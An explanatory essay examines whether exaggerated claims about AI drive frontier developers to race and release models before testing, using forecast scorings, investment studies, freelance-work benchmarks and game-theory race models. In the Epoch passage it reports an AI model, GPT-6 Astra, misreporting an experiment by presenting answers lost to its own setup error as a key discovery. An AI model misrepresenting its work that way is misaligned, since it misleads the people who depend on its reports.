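# AI hype as a cause of racing and premature deployment

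## The argument and its causal links

Many AI industry critics and AI governance researchers argue that exaggerated claims about AI make the technology more dangerous. They say the claims attract money, the money and excitement push companies to compete harder, and companies in a hurry release AI systems before checking them properly. Examples of exaggeration cannot settle whether this argument is right, because the exaggeration may not have sped anyone up, and companies may be rushing mainly for other reasons.

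The AI boom began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI put a chatbot called ChatGPT online. OpenAI (2022) announced it as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes went along with harmful instructions. According to a journalistic account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Staff who did know bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people tried it within five days. The product that set off the boom was therefore launched with fairly modest claims, which does not quite fit the simplest version of the argument.

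Investment took longer to grow. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investment in AI companies worldwide was about $113 billion in 2022, fell to $104 billion in 2023, and reached $344.7 billion in 2025. Established companies now spend more than that themselves. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, which includes data centers and chips. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), the first four alone will spend more than $720 billion, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. Some investors have become nervous. Four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

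This rush might shorten safety testing. Before a release, a developer can run evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks, to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for example. Red-teamers look for ways around the model's safeguards by sending it hostile or devious requests. The developer then retrains the model or adds filters and tests again, because a fix for one fault can cause another. Some developers also give outside testers early access. Practice in 2022 was simpler. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human rankings of its answers, and it used an automatic filter that it expected to miss some unsafe content. It asked users to report problems so that it could improve later versions, and called this "iterative deployment". All this work takes time, and a developer earns nothing from customers on a model that is still in testing.

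### Hype, racing and premature deployment

Hype means claims about AI, or investor expectations built on them, that go beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, uses a stricter standard, under which any claim about performance or capability is hype unless reproducible research or rigorous theory supports it. By that standard, it is hype to say that a model understands language when the only evidence is a high score on a multiple-choice test. Under the first definition, whether a forecast is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on whether it comes true.

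Racing is competition in which each developer speeds up because it expects rivals to gain from arriving first. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models of their time. Deployment is premature when a developer releases a model earlier, or with fewer checks, than it would have chosen to without rivals. The standard is the developer's own preference rather than a fixed level of safety, so a dangerous release by a reckless company with no competitors would not count as premature. An early release by a company that sincerely believes in learning from early users may not count either.

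The argument has to distinguish hype from accurate excitement, because true claims can also start a race. If a company truthfully announces that its new model can do a week of a programmer's work in an hour, its rivals will hurry. To blame hype, one has to show that exaggeration made companies move faster than accurate claims alone would have.

Thais recommends outside audits of performance claims and using existing consumer-protection and fraud law against exaggeration, and expects enforcement to make developers less willing to release under-tested systems. That could well work if exaggeration is what makes them hurry. If they are hurrying because of real capability, an audit that confirms a company's claims might alarm its rivals further.

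### Four links

The argument breaks into four steps:

1. Claims about AI run ahead of the evidence.
2. Money and attention follow those claims.
3. Developers come to expect a larger prize or a closer rival, and speed up.
4. They shorten testing or release early.

*The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) briefly sets out most of this chain. It says that expectations of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) stimulate investment and rapid deployment, and that predictions of its imminent arrival encourage organizations to move before their competitors. Each step needs separate evidence.

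To show that claims about AI have run ahead of the evidence, the claims must be specific enough to check, and they must mostly overstate. One executive's rash interview proves little. Better evidence would be a set of dated forecasts that were mostly too high, or product claims that independent tests mostly failed to confirm. If forecasters who expected fast progress were about right, the argument would have to rest on other kinds of claims.

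The size of the boom does not prove that money follows hype, because investment would also have risen if AI companies had simply been selling a good product. Better evidence would be investors paying for the claims themselves, for instance by valuing one company above another with similar products and revenue because it makes bolder claims about AI. A rise in total private AI investment also cannot explain any hurry among developers in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, because the total fell that year. Money could still have shifted toward chatbot companies within that total.

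Evidence that developers sped up because their expectations changed would have to come from inside companies or from decisions that outsiders can date. It could be a memo that gives a competitor's expected progress as the reason for a new schedule, or a launch that managers moved forward after a rival's announcement. A company that releases faster because its engineers finished sooner is not racing in the relevant sense. Investment can increase the reward for winning and pay for the computing power to compete, but it can also pay for safety staff and longer tests.

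Early release is the easiest step in the argument to observe, but perhaps the hardest to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the mechanism as a collective action problem in which one company cuts testing to deploy faster, the others follow, and all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, with little change in their relative positions. Comparing the testing a developer planned with the testing it did would help confirm this. A short test period is weak evidence of reduced testing, since testing can become more efficient. Developers also have a selfish reason to be careful. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected them to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", an accident that would turn the public and regulators against the industry.

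The argument as a whole can be doubtful even if each of its four steps is plausible. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 40% chance. The causation may also run in the other direction. Thais argues that plentiful funding combined with short deadlines rewards researchers for exaggerating how fast and how original their work is, and for playing down safety concerns. If so, money and hype produce each other, and a company that is already racing has a motive to make bolder claims to fund its next round of work.

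Hype can also cause harm without a race. Thais gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the healthcare software company Epic sold to hospitals. An outside audit found that the tool missed most cases, despite performance claims to the contrary. A seller who overclaims and buyers who believe the claims are enough to explain this harmful deployment.

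### Who makes the argument

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, said the hype over generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) was prompting companies to release products very quickly. West said companies were "experimenting in the wild" when they could have taken time to reduce the risks first. Amba Kak, the institute's executive director and a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, feared that the "hysteria and hype" around ever faster launches put at risk the progress made on responsible release practices and on the case for regulation. Both remarks link hype directly to how companies release products. They are the judgments of experienced observers and don't include measurements of how much testing companies skipped.

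In *What AI companies can do today to help* (February 2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, advised AI companies to avoid "hype and acceleration". He thought the world was not ready for transformative AI and would be better off if it took longer to arrive. Research on making AI systems do what people intend was at a very early stage, as were security and safety standards, and he hoped that understanding of the risks would grow with time. He also worried that too much money arriving too fast would produce many incautious companies racing each other. The version on his own site, Cold Takes, also describes a contest in which cautious developers need to be far enough ahead of incautious ones to take their time.

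Some people objected that it was too late to avoid hype. Karnofsky replied that media cycles pass and that investment still had a lot of room to grow. Private investment did roughly triple between 2022 and 2025. Others thought hype was useful because it shows society what is coming. He answered that it gives a skewed picture, because people grasp AI's power more easily than its dangers and may conclude that people like themselves should build it. He also granted that delay has drawbacks. A worse government might lead by the time the technology arrives, or a larger stock of computers might make the change more abrupt. He called his view a "best guess", and disclosed that his wife worked at the AI company Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

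Karnofsky wanted fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers", and a breakthrough paper can be entirely accurate. Much of his advice is about attention, whether or not exaggeration caused it. It better supports the claim that excitement speeds up a race than the claim that false excitement does.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, examines promises about AGI that nobody can check yet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype soon fades, when the product arrives and disappoints. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilization at some undefined later time, so attention and investment can continue without the promise being tested. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", he set no date by which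 the prediction could be proved wrong. Venture capitalists, who back young companies in the hope of enormous returns, encourage founders to overpromise in this way. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such promises make regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural guardians of the future.

Some of the promises are more specific. The same paper includes a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now close. The paper also assumes that AGI is almost wholly speculative, which has become harder to defend as AI systems have improved. Its account of venture capital fits 2026 less well than it fitted the early boom, because so much of the spending now comes from some of the largest companies in the world. Its evidence consists of statements and documents from AGI's promoters, so it supports conclusions about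 claims and money far more than about how long anyone tested a model.

These critics have different concerns. Myers West and Kak worry about people whom faulty products may harm now. Karnofsky worries about losing time to prepare before much stronger systems exist, and Belsunces Gonçalves worries about the public losing its say in the matter. They would also disagree on a remedy. Kak wants regulators involved, while Karnofsky, in the same 2023 essay, advised companies not to try to get governments to pay more attention to AI.

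### Rival explanations

Companies may be racing simply because AI works and people want it. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that revenue at the leading companies grew at historically fast rates. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, saw strong demand as well as enormous spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. This explanation is probably the most serious rival to the hype argument. If it is right, the race would go on much as before without exaggerated claims about AI. Still, companies can overestimate a real opportunity. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 the share of organizations using AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, was still in single digits in nearly every business function. A race can also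 be dangerous without exaggeration. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a laboratory game chose the unsafe option more readily.

Another explanation is that rivalry between governments drives the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival state. Regulation can sometimes stop companies from undercutting one another on safety, but no higher authority can do the same for the United States and China. On this view, calmer marketing by AI companies would change little. The two explanations overlap, however, if officials' fears come from what the industry tells them. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of an AGI arms race helps to justify aggressive investment.

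Some critics go further and treat the warnings of danger as part of the hype. Belsunces Gonçalves applies the phrase "wishful worries" to imagined catastrophes that draw attention from present problems and make technology leaders look like responsible guardians. A company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity is also calling it extremely powerful. This view accepts that hype drives the race but counts the industry's safety-minded critics, presumably including Karnofsky, among the people producing it. A warning backed by good evidence would not be hype under the definition above, even if it raised a company's share price. It could still speed up the race if people who heard it decided that they should build the technology first.

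## How exaggerated the claims were, and what investors rewarded

Most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 with dates attached underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it, though Todd thinks only by a little. Anyone who took a chief executive's "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

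Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025, so he is scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
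| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's guesses for the two test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief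 executive, had predicted this sort of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he reports many of his own mistakes, and in most of them he predicted too little progress. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a test score can rise once it starts to double. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same growth would later take it from 10% to 20%, while someone who expects linear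 growth would predict 12%.

His one possible overestimate is his prediction of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the frontier developers by the end of 2026. He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Anyone who promised an immediate economic transformation was exaggerating, even if they were right about the technology.

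Todd scores forecasts by how they turned out, not by the evidence behind them, and Schmidt may have been lucky. But when experts, superforecasters and the public all guess too low, it is hard to argue that exaggeration was the common error. A better objection is that the hype argument is mainly about what companies and their leaders said in public, where investors and rivals would hear it, rather than numbers submitted to a forecasting panel.

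AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI and marks each as a hit or a miss once its deadline passes. By September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only one had come true, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four settled forecasts were wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce during it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted much earlier that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

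Five forecasts are too few to support a percentage, and a site that collects attention-getting predictions will favor bold ones. Hit-or-miss grading also treats a forecast that comes true eight months late the same as one that never comes true. The two scorings are therefore compatible. Company leaders often predicted the right developments but expected them too soon.

This narrows the first link of the hype argument, since the exaggeration is mostly about how soon advances will arrive. Such errors could matter a lot in a race. A developer that expects a rival's breakthrough in six months, when it is really 18 months away, has reason to hurry and may cut a test it had ample time to finish. Developers may well discount each other's boasts, though, because they know how their own projects are going.

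### Tests of paid work

High test scores can exaggerate what AI can do for an employer. The Remote Labor Index partly avoids this problem by testing AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

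When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize the work before delivery. It did not rerun the older models under the same conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the models themselves. Still, the change in conditions would need to have had a very large effect to account for the whole sixteenfold increase in 13 months.

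The center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. Its grades matched those of people on the older models, because the researchers had tuned it to do so, but it badly overrated the new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human evaluators passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they passed 8.33%. One reason is that checking the work takes the same computer skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. A company that relied on automated grading could therefore advertise a success rate two or three times too high without lying. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it would have been a decent guide to whether models were improving.

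An accurate measurement of task length can also mislead people who take it as a statement about work in general. In programming, AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so "AI can now do three-hour tasks" is a useful summary. On the Remote Labor Index, however, an agent's success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes but could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

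In October, the research group Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) still counts that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key discovery about the models.

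A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores.

The complete absence of passes makes AI look less capable than it is, because testers who remove the tasks AI can do are left with ones it can't. Before the October results, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The result is good evidence that models could not replace Epoch's researchers in November 2026, but weaker evidence about how much of their work AI could take over.

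A claim can therefore be wrong about today's product but right about the trend. Someone who said in October 2025 that AI agents could do freelancers' work would have been wrong about more than 97% of the projects in the index. By November 2026, the best agent could do about two in five. A customer who believed the claim in 2025 and dismissed their freelancers would have been left with most of the work undone, while an investor who believed it and bought shares in the company making the agents might have made a lot of money.

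False claims about present products lead hospitals and employers to use systems that don't work, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool. But developers deciding how fast to move care more about where the technology is heading and when it will get there. Boosters have mostly been right so far about where it is heading, so exaggeration explains the race less well than it seemed to in 2023.

### What investors paid for

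To show that investors reward exaggeration, a study needs to measure what a company says about AI separately from its actual work on it. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) attempts this for non-financial companies listed in mainland China, from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. Its subject is AI washing, or overstating how much a company or product uses AI, usually to attract customers or investors.

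Wen and Guo score a company's talk about AI by multiplying how often AI terms appear in its financial reports by how exaggerated its investor slides are. The first measure gives extra weight to terms that are rare in other companies' reports. The second is a rating by Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads both images and text. Slides matter because a company can write a sober annual report and still exaggerate in the visuals it shows investors. A separate score for action combines the share of patents that cover core algorithms, the amount of AI-related intangible assets on the balance sheet and the share of pay that goes to key technical staff. Wen and Guo merge these three using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the single figure that best captures how they vary together.

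A company's score for talk did not significantly predict its later score for action, and the gap between the two was wider among companies that had trouble raising money. These companies have a motive to talk up their technology, since an exciting story about it can reassure a lender much as collateral would.

Investors rewarded exaggerated AI claims at first. In the three to six months after disclosure, shares in companies with high AI-washing scores rose more than market movements would explain. Between six and 12 months after disclosure, they did worse than those movements would explain. Social security funds and the larger mutual funds recognized the exaggeration, partly by visiting the companies, and reduced their holdings. Short-term investors seeking to profit from the AI theme, by contrast, tend to buy more. After the long-term funds sold, analysts lowered their ratings and small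 investors sold as well.

These results support the second link, at least for a few months at a time, but they fit the next link badly. If hype drove ordinary companies to race, the ones that talked most should have later invested more in AI, and they didn't. Industries with more AI washing later produced fewer high-quality patents, so exaggeration may even have held back real technical work. The measurements are imperfect, because Qwen-VL's ratings of exaggeration may not match an investor's. A company that makes good use of rented AI would also have few patents or AI assets of its own, and could look as if it only talked about AI.

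The pattern in the US is similar. According to Wen and Guo, a 2025 study by Li compared US companies' statements about AI with their hiring of AI specialists. After Li controlled for lasting differences between companies, past talk barely predicted future hiring. Talk raised share prices around earnings announcements, but only real investment was associated with above-market returns over the next 180 trading days. Funds that specialize in AI mostly held companies that were really investing in it.

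Regulators have punished some of the cruder exaggerated claims. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

Frontier developers may not work the same way. A typical listed company can talk about AI while making its money from something else, and outsiders may have no easy way to check its claims. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the AI itself. Outside testers can try a new model within weeks, and customers can leave if it disappoints. These developers also clearly invest in what they talk about, so the gap between talk and investment that Wen and Guo measure would probably be small for them.

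In another respect, frontier developers' claims may be harder to check. A fund manager can visit a factory and find out whether it has any AI engineers, but a visit to OpenAI would not settle whether superintelligence is a few years away. What Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype has no deadline, so a correction like the one that came within a year for Chinese companies could take much longer. The two developers also had no publicly traded shares during most of the boom, so there was no share price to jump after a bold claim and sink later.

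Frontier developers' revenue is the best evidence that investors were paying for something real. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of exceptionally fast progress, projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's was around $65 billion at that point. Investors can still pay too much for a technology they are right about. Wen and Guo separated the investment that followed exaggeration from the investment that followed results, but no study has done this for frontier developers.

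### The pressure of a high valuation

A company's valuation depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn later, so managers of a very highly valued company have high expectations to meet. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify them. Anthropic went public two months later. Both companies also have to keep customers from switching to models that anyone can download, which can be cheaper to run.

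Companies are spending so much on AI that they would find it hard to earn the money back slowly. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. That averages more than $1.4 trillion a year, about 14 times the combined annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July. The comparison is rough because many other companies will share the cost and the income, but it gives some idea of how much growth investors are counting on. A developer that delayed a model for three months of extra testing would be asking its investors to wait longer for that growth.

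Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he did not believe companies could scale AI safely. He wants them to stop using their computing power to improve models. Todd ranks *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team wrote, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. So one of the race's harshest critics also helped make one of the most accurate forecasts of its speed, and his case against the race does not depend on AI being overhyped.

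Mills also quotes people who are more hopeful. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks people can work out how to scale the models safely, partly by making them open. Optimists also point out that a company that sells an unsafe product may face civil or even criminal liability. That gives investors a financial reason to want testing, although they may worry less about a lawsuit in three years than about a rival's launch next month.

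The pressure Mills describes comes from the size of the valuation. Even if Anthropic is worth what investors paid, its managers have to deliver the growth needed to justify that price. Hype adds to the pressure only to the extent that it raised the price above what the evidence supported, and nobody has measured that excess.

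## What race models and an experiment show

A company that overestimates what AI is worth could release a model untested and lead a better-informed rival to do the same. In an invented example, two firms each have a finished model and can either test it first or release it now. If they release at the same time, they share the market equally. If only one releases early, it gets 70% of the market, the other firm gets 20%, and the remaining 10% disappears. A firm that releases without testing also expects to lose 10 through lawsuits, repairs and angry customers.

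| Market size the firm believes in | Its choice | Payoff if the rival tests | Payoff if the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Test | 20 | 8 |
| 40 | Release early | 18 | 10 |
| 80 | Test | 40 | 16 |
| 80 | Release early | 46 | 30 |

The market is really worth 40. If both firms know this and expect each other to test, both test and get 20, because releasing alone would bring only 18. Suppose one firm comes to believe that the market is worth 80. It expects 46 from releasing alone and 40 from testing, so it releases. Its rival still has the right figure, but it would now get 8 from testing and 10 from releasing, so it releases too. Both firms end up with 10 instead of 20.

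Both firms may release early even if neither believes the hype. If both know that the market is worth 40 but each thinks the other believes the higher figure, each expects its rival to release early and does the same, to get 10 rather than 8. A firm that doesn't believe the hype does better by releasing early whenever it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 50%. Private research into the true size of the market would not help these firms, because each would also need to know that the other had seen the research and believed it.

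The example also shows when hype makes no difference. A firm that values the market at more than 50 will release early whatever its rival does. If the market really is worth 80, firms with accurate forecasts rush too, and get 30 each instead of 40. The revenue of frontier developers has grown so fast that their real market could well be large enough to have this effect. If the true value is below about 33, a firm that estimates it accurately keeps testing even after its rival has released. Hype can therefore start a race that accurate beliefs would not, but only for some market sizes.

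### When firms wait for each other

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes a fuller version of this choice. Each of two firms can release its product in the first of two periods, or spend that period beta testing and then decide whether to release it. Testing never identifies a safe product as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the damage and can then withdraw it. A firm that releases a safe product early gets a first-mover advantage, keeping more than half the market when its rival arrives.

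There are several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improves the product, and an assistant that has learned someone's habits is annoying to replace. A developer can also use its best model to help build the next one. But Choi and colleagues note that the advantage from data may be weaker where rivals can get the same data, or where extra data soon stops helping.

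To illustrate the model, suppose a safe product earns a lone seller 1 per period, an unsafe one costs it 5, and any product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing early then loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If beta testing is perfect, two firms acting together would wait. But if one firm releases early alone and both products turn out to be safe, it keeps, say, 80% of the market in the second period instead of half. If the chance that both are safe is 72%, this advantage is worth 0.216 on average, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.2, so both firms release early.

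If the early firm would keep only 70% of the market, its advantage is worth 0.144, which is less than the expected loss from releasing early alone. If the rival is also releasing early, the firm would serve only half the market in the first period and bear only half the expected loss. That loss is 0.1, and releasing early still protects 0.144, so the firm is better off joining in. Each firm would therefore do whatever it expected the other to do, whether that was waiting or releasing early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

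Nobody in the model holds mistaken beliefs, but hype could introduce them. If hype convinces a firm that second-period profits will be twice as large, the 0.144 becomes 0.288 and the firm releases early whatever its rival does. Exaggerating how much of the market the first firm will keep has a similar effect.

Competition can also cause too much waiting. Many AI products rely on similar underlying models, so if one is unsafe, the others probably are too. When tests are poor, a firm can learn more by watching what happens to a rival's customers than by testing its own product. Each firm then hopes the other will release first, and fewer firms release early than would be best for the two together. Excess waiting happens at higher levels of risk than racing does. At still higher levels, neither firm would release early even if the two cooperated.

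Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability carefully, because a firm that had to pay for all the damage it caused, but received only part of the benefits, would be too cautious. If customers gain 4 for every 1 the firm earns, and an unsafe product does 100 in damage, the firm should pay 20. Liability alone does not end the race, though, since each firm still wants to get ahead of the other. Ending it requires a smaller first-mover advantage, or a regulator who judges the risk directly. In the invented example, if the lone releaser's share were cut from 70% to 60%, even the firm that believes in a market of 80 would test first without changing its belief, because it would expect 38 from releasing and 40 from waiting.

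### Beliefs about rivals

Developers also hurry because of what they believe about each other's progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an influential model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends it. In the model, each team starts with some capability and gives up speed to make its AI safer. The fastest team wins, and its safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster for everyone. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. If a rival's victory would be 60% as bad as a disaster and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, there would be no risk.

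News about a rival therefore raises the risk if the rival is close and lowers it if the rival is distant. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, overall, knowing more about everyone's position could raise the risk. But they assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, even by a small margin.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck affect who wins. Luck matters less as decisiveness rises, meaning that a small lead in performance does more to raise the chance of winning. By their formula, a team that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. When luck matters a lot, a team has little reason to cut safety for a small gain in speed.

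This partly reverses the 2016 result. Teams that can see each other may discover that they are close and cut safety sharply, or that they are far apart and relax. Secrecy is dangerous because weak teams take risks to catch up without knowing whether they have any chance. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where the teams would hate to lose, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Outside audits of AI companies' claims could therefore calm a race or intensify it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can hide what they can do, which is another reason for openness.

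Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers understand how effort turns into results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the US government began to spend far more on the bomb. On this view, exaggerated confidence that researchers know how to build AGI could make a race more dangerous, even without any claim about who is ahead.

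The same paper gives a historical example of hype speeding up a rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did estimate that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, but the Americans responded by quickly building their own. By 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

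The boast probably explains the early hurry better than it explains the rest of the buildup. The United States built nearly all of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after learning that it was ahead. A real achievement could also cause a rush. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite program a higher priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

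Making losing less painful can calm a race without changing what developers believe about each other. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If the companies pledge half and consider the donations only 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety in the earlier case with a lead of 0.3 would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and a company that has just become extremely powerful may not do so.

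### More money and more competitors

One overexcited developer may be enough to lower everyone's standards. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Loose restrictions make the technology more competitive but may cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends on the least careful developer, so anyone more careful gives up part of the prize without making the world safer. All of them therefore end up equally careful, and the most care they can sustain depends only on the developer that most wants to win. If hype doubles the value that this developer puts on winning, its sober rivals have to become less careful too, much as in the invented example. Even when all the developers are sober, complete recklessness is a possible outcome in the model, though Polborn mostly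 assumes that they settle on something better.

A catastrophe that would hit everyone may not deter a firm from following a rival's release. In the invented example, suppose that both firms would lose 10 if either made an untested release, and that a second release would add no further harm. Once one firm has released, the other loses 10 whatever it does. It now compares 10 with –2, so it has an even stronger reason to follow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a general version of this argument, in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision about when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The difference probably depends on whether a firm thinks its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. Frightening warnings won't slow down a firm that thinks its rivals will cause a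 disaster anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more investment can make AGI either safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are competing. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few enough competitors, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources lower the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Above a critical number of competitors, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and extra resources make catastrophe more likely. They race anyway because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part.

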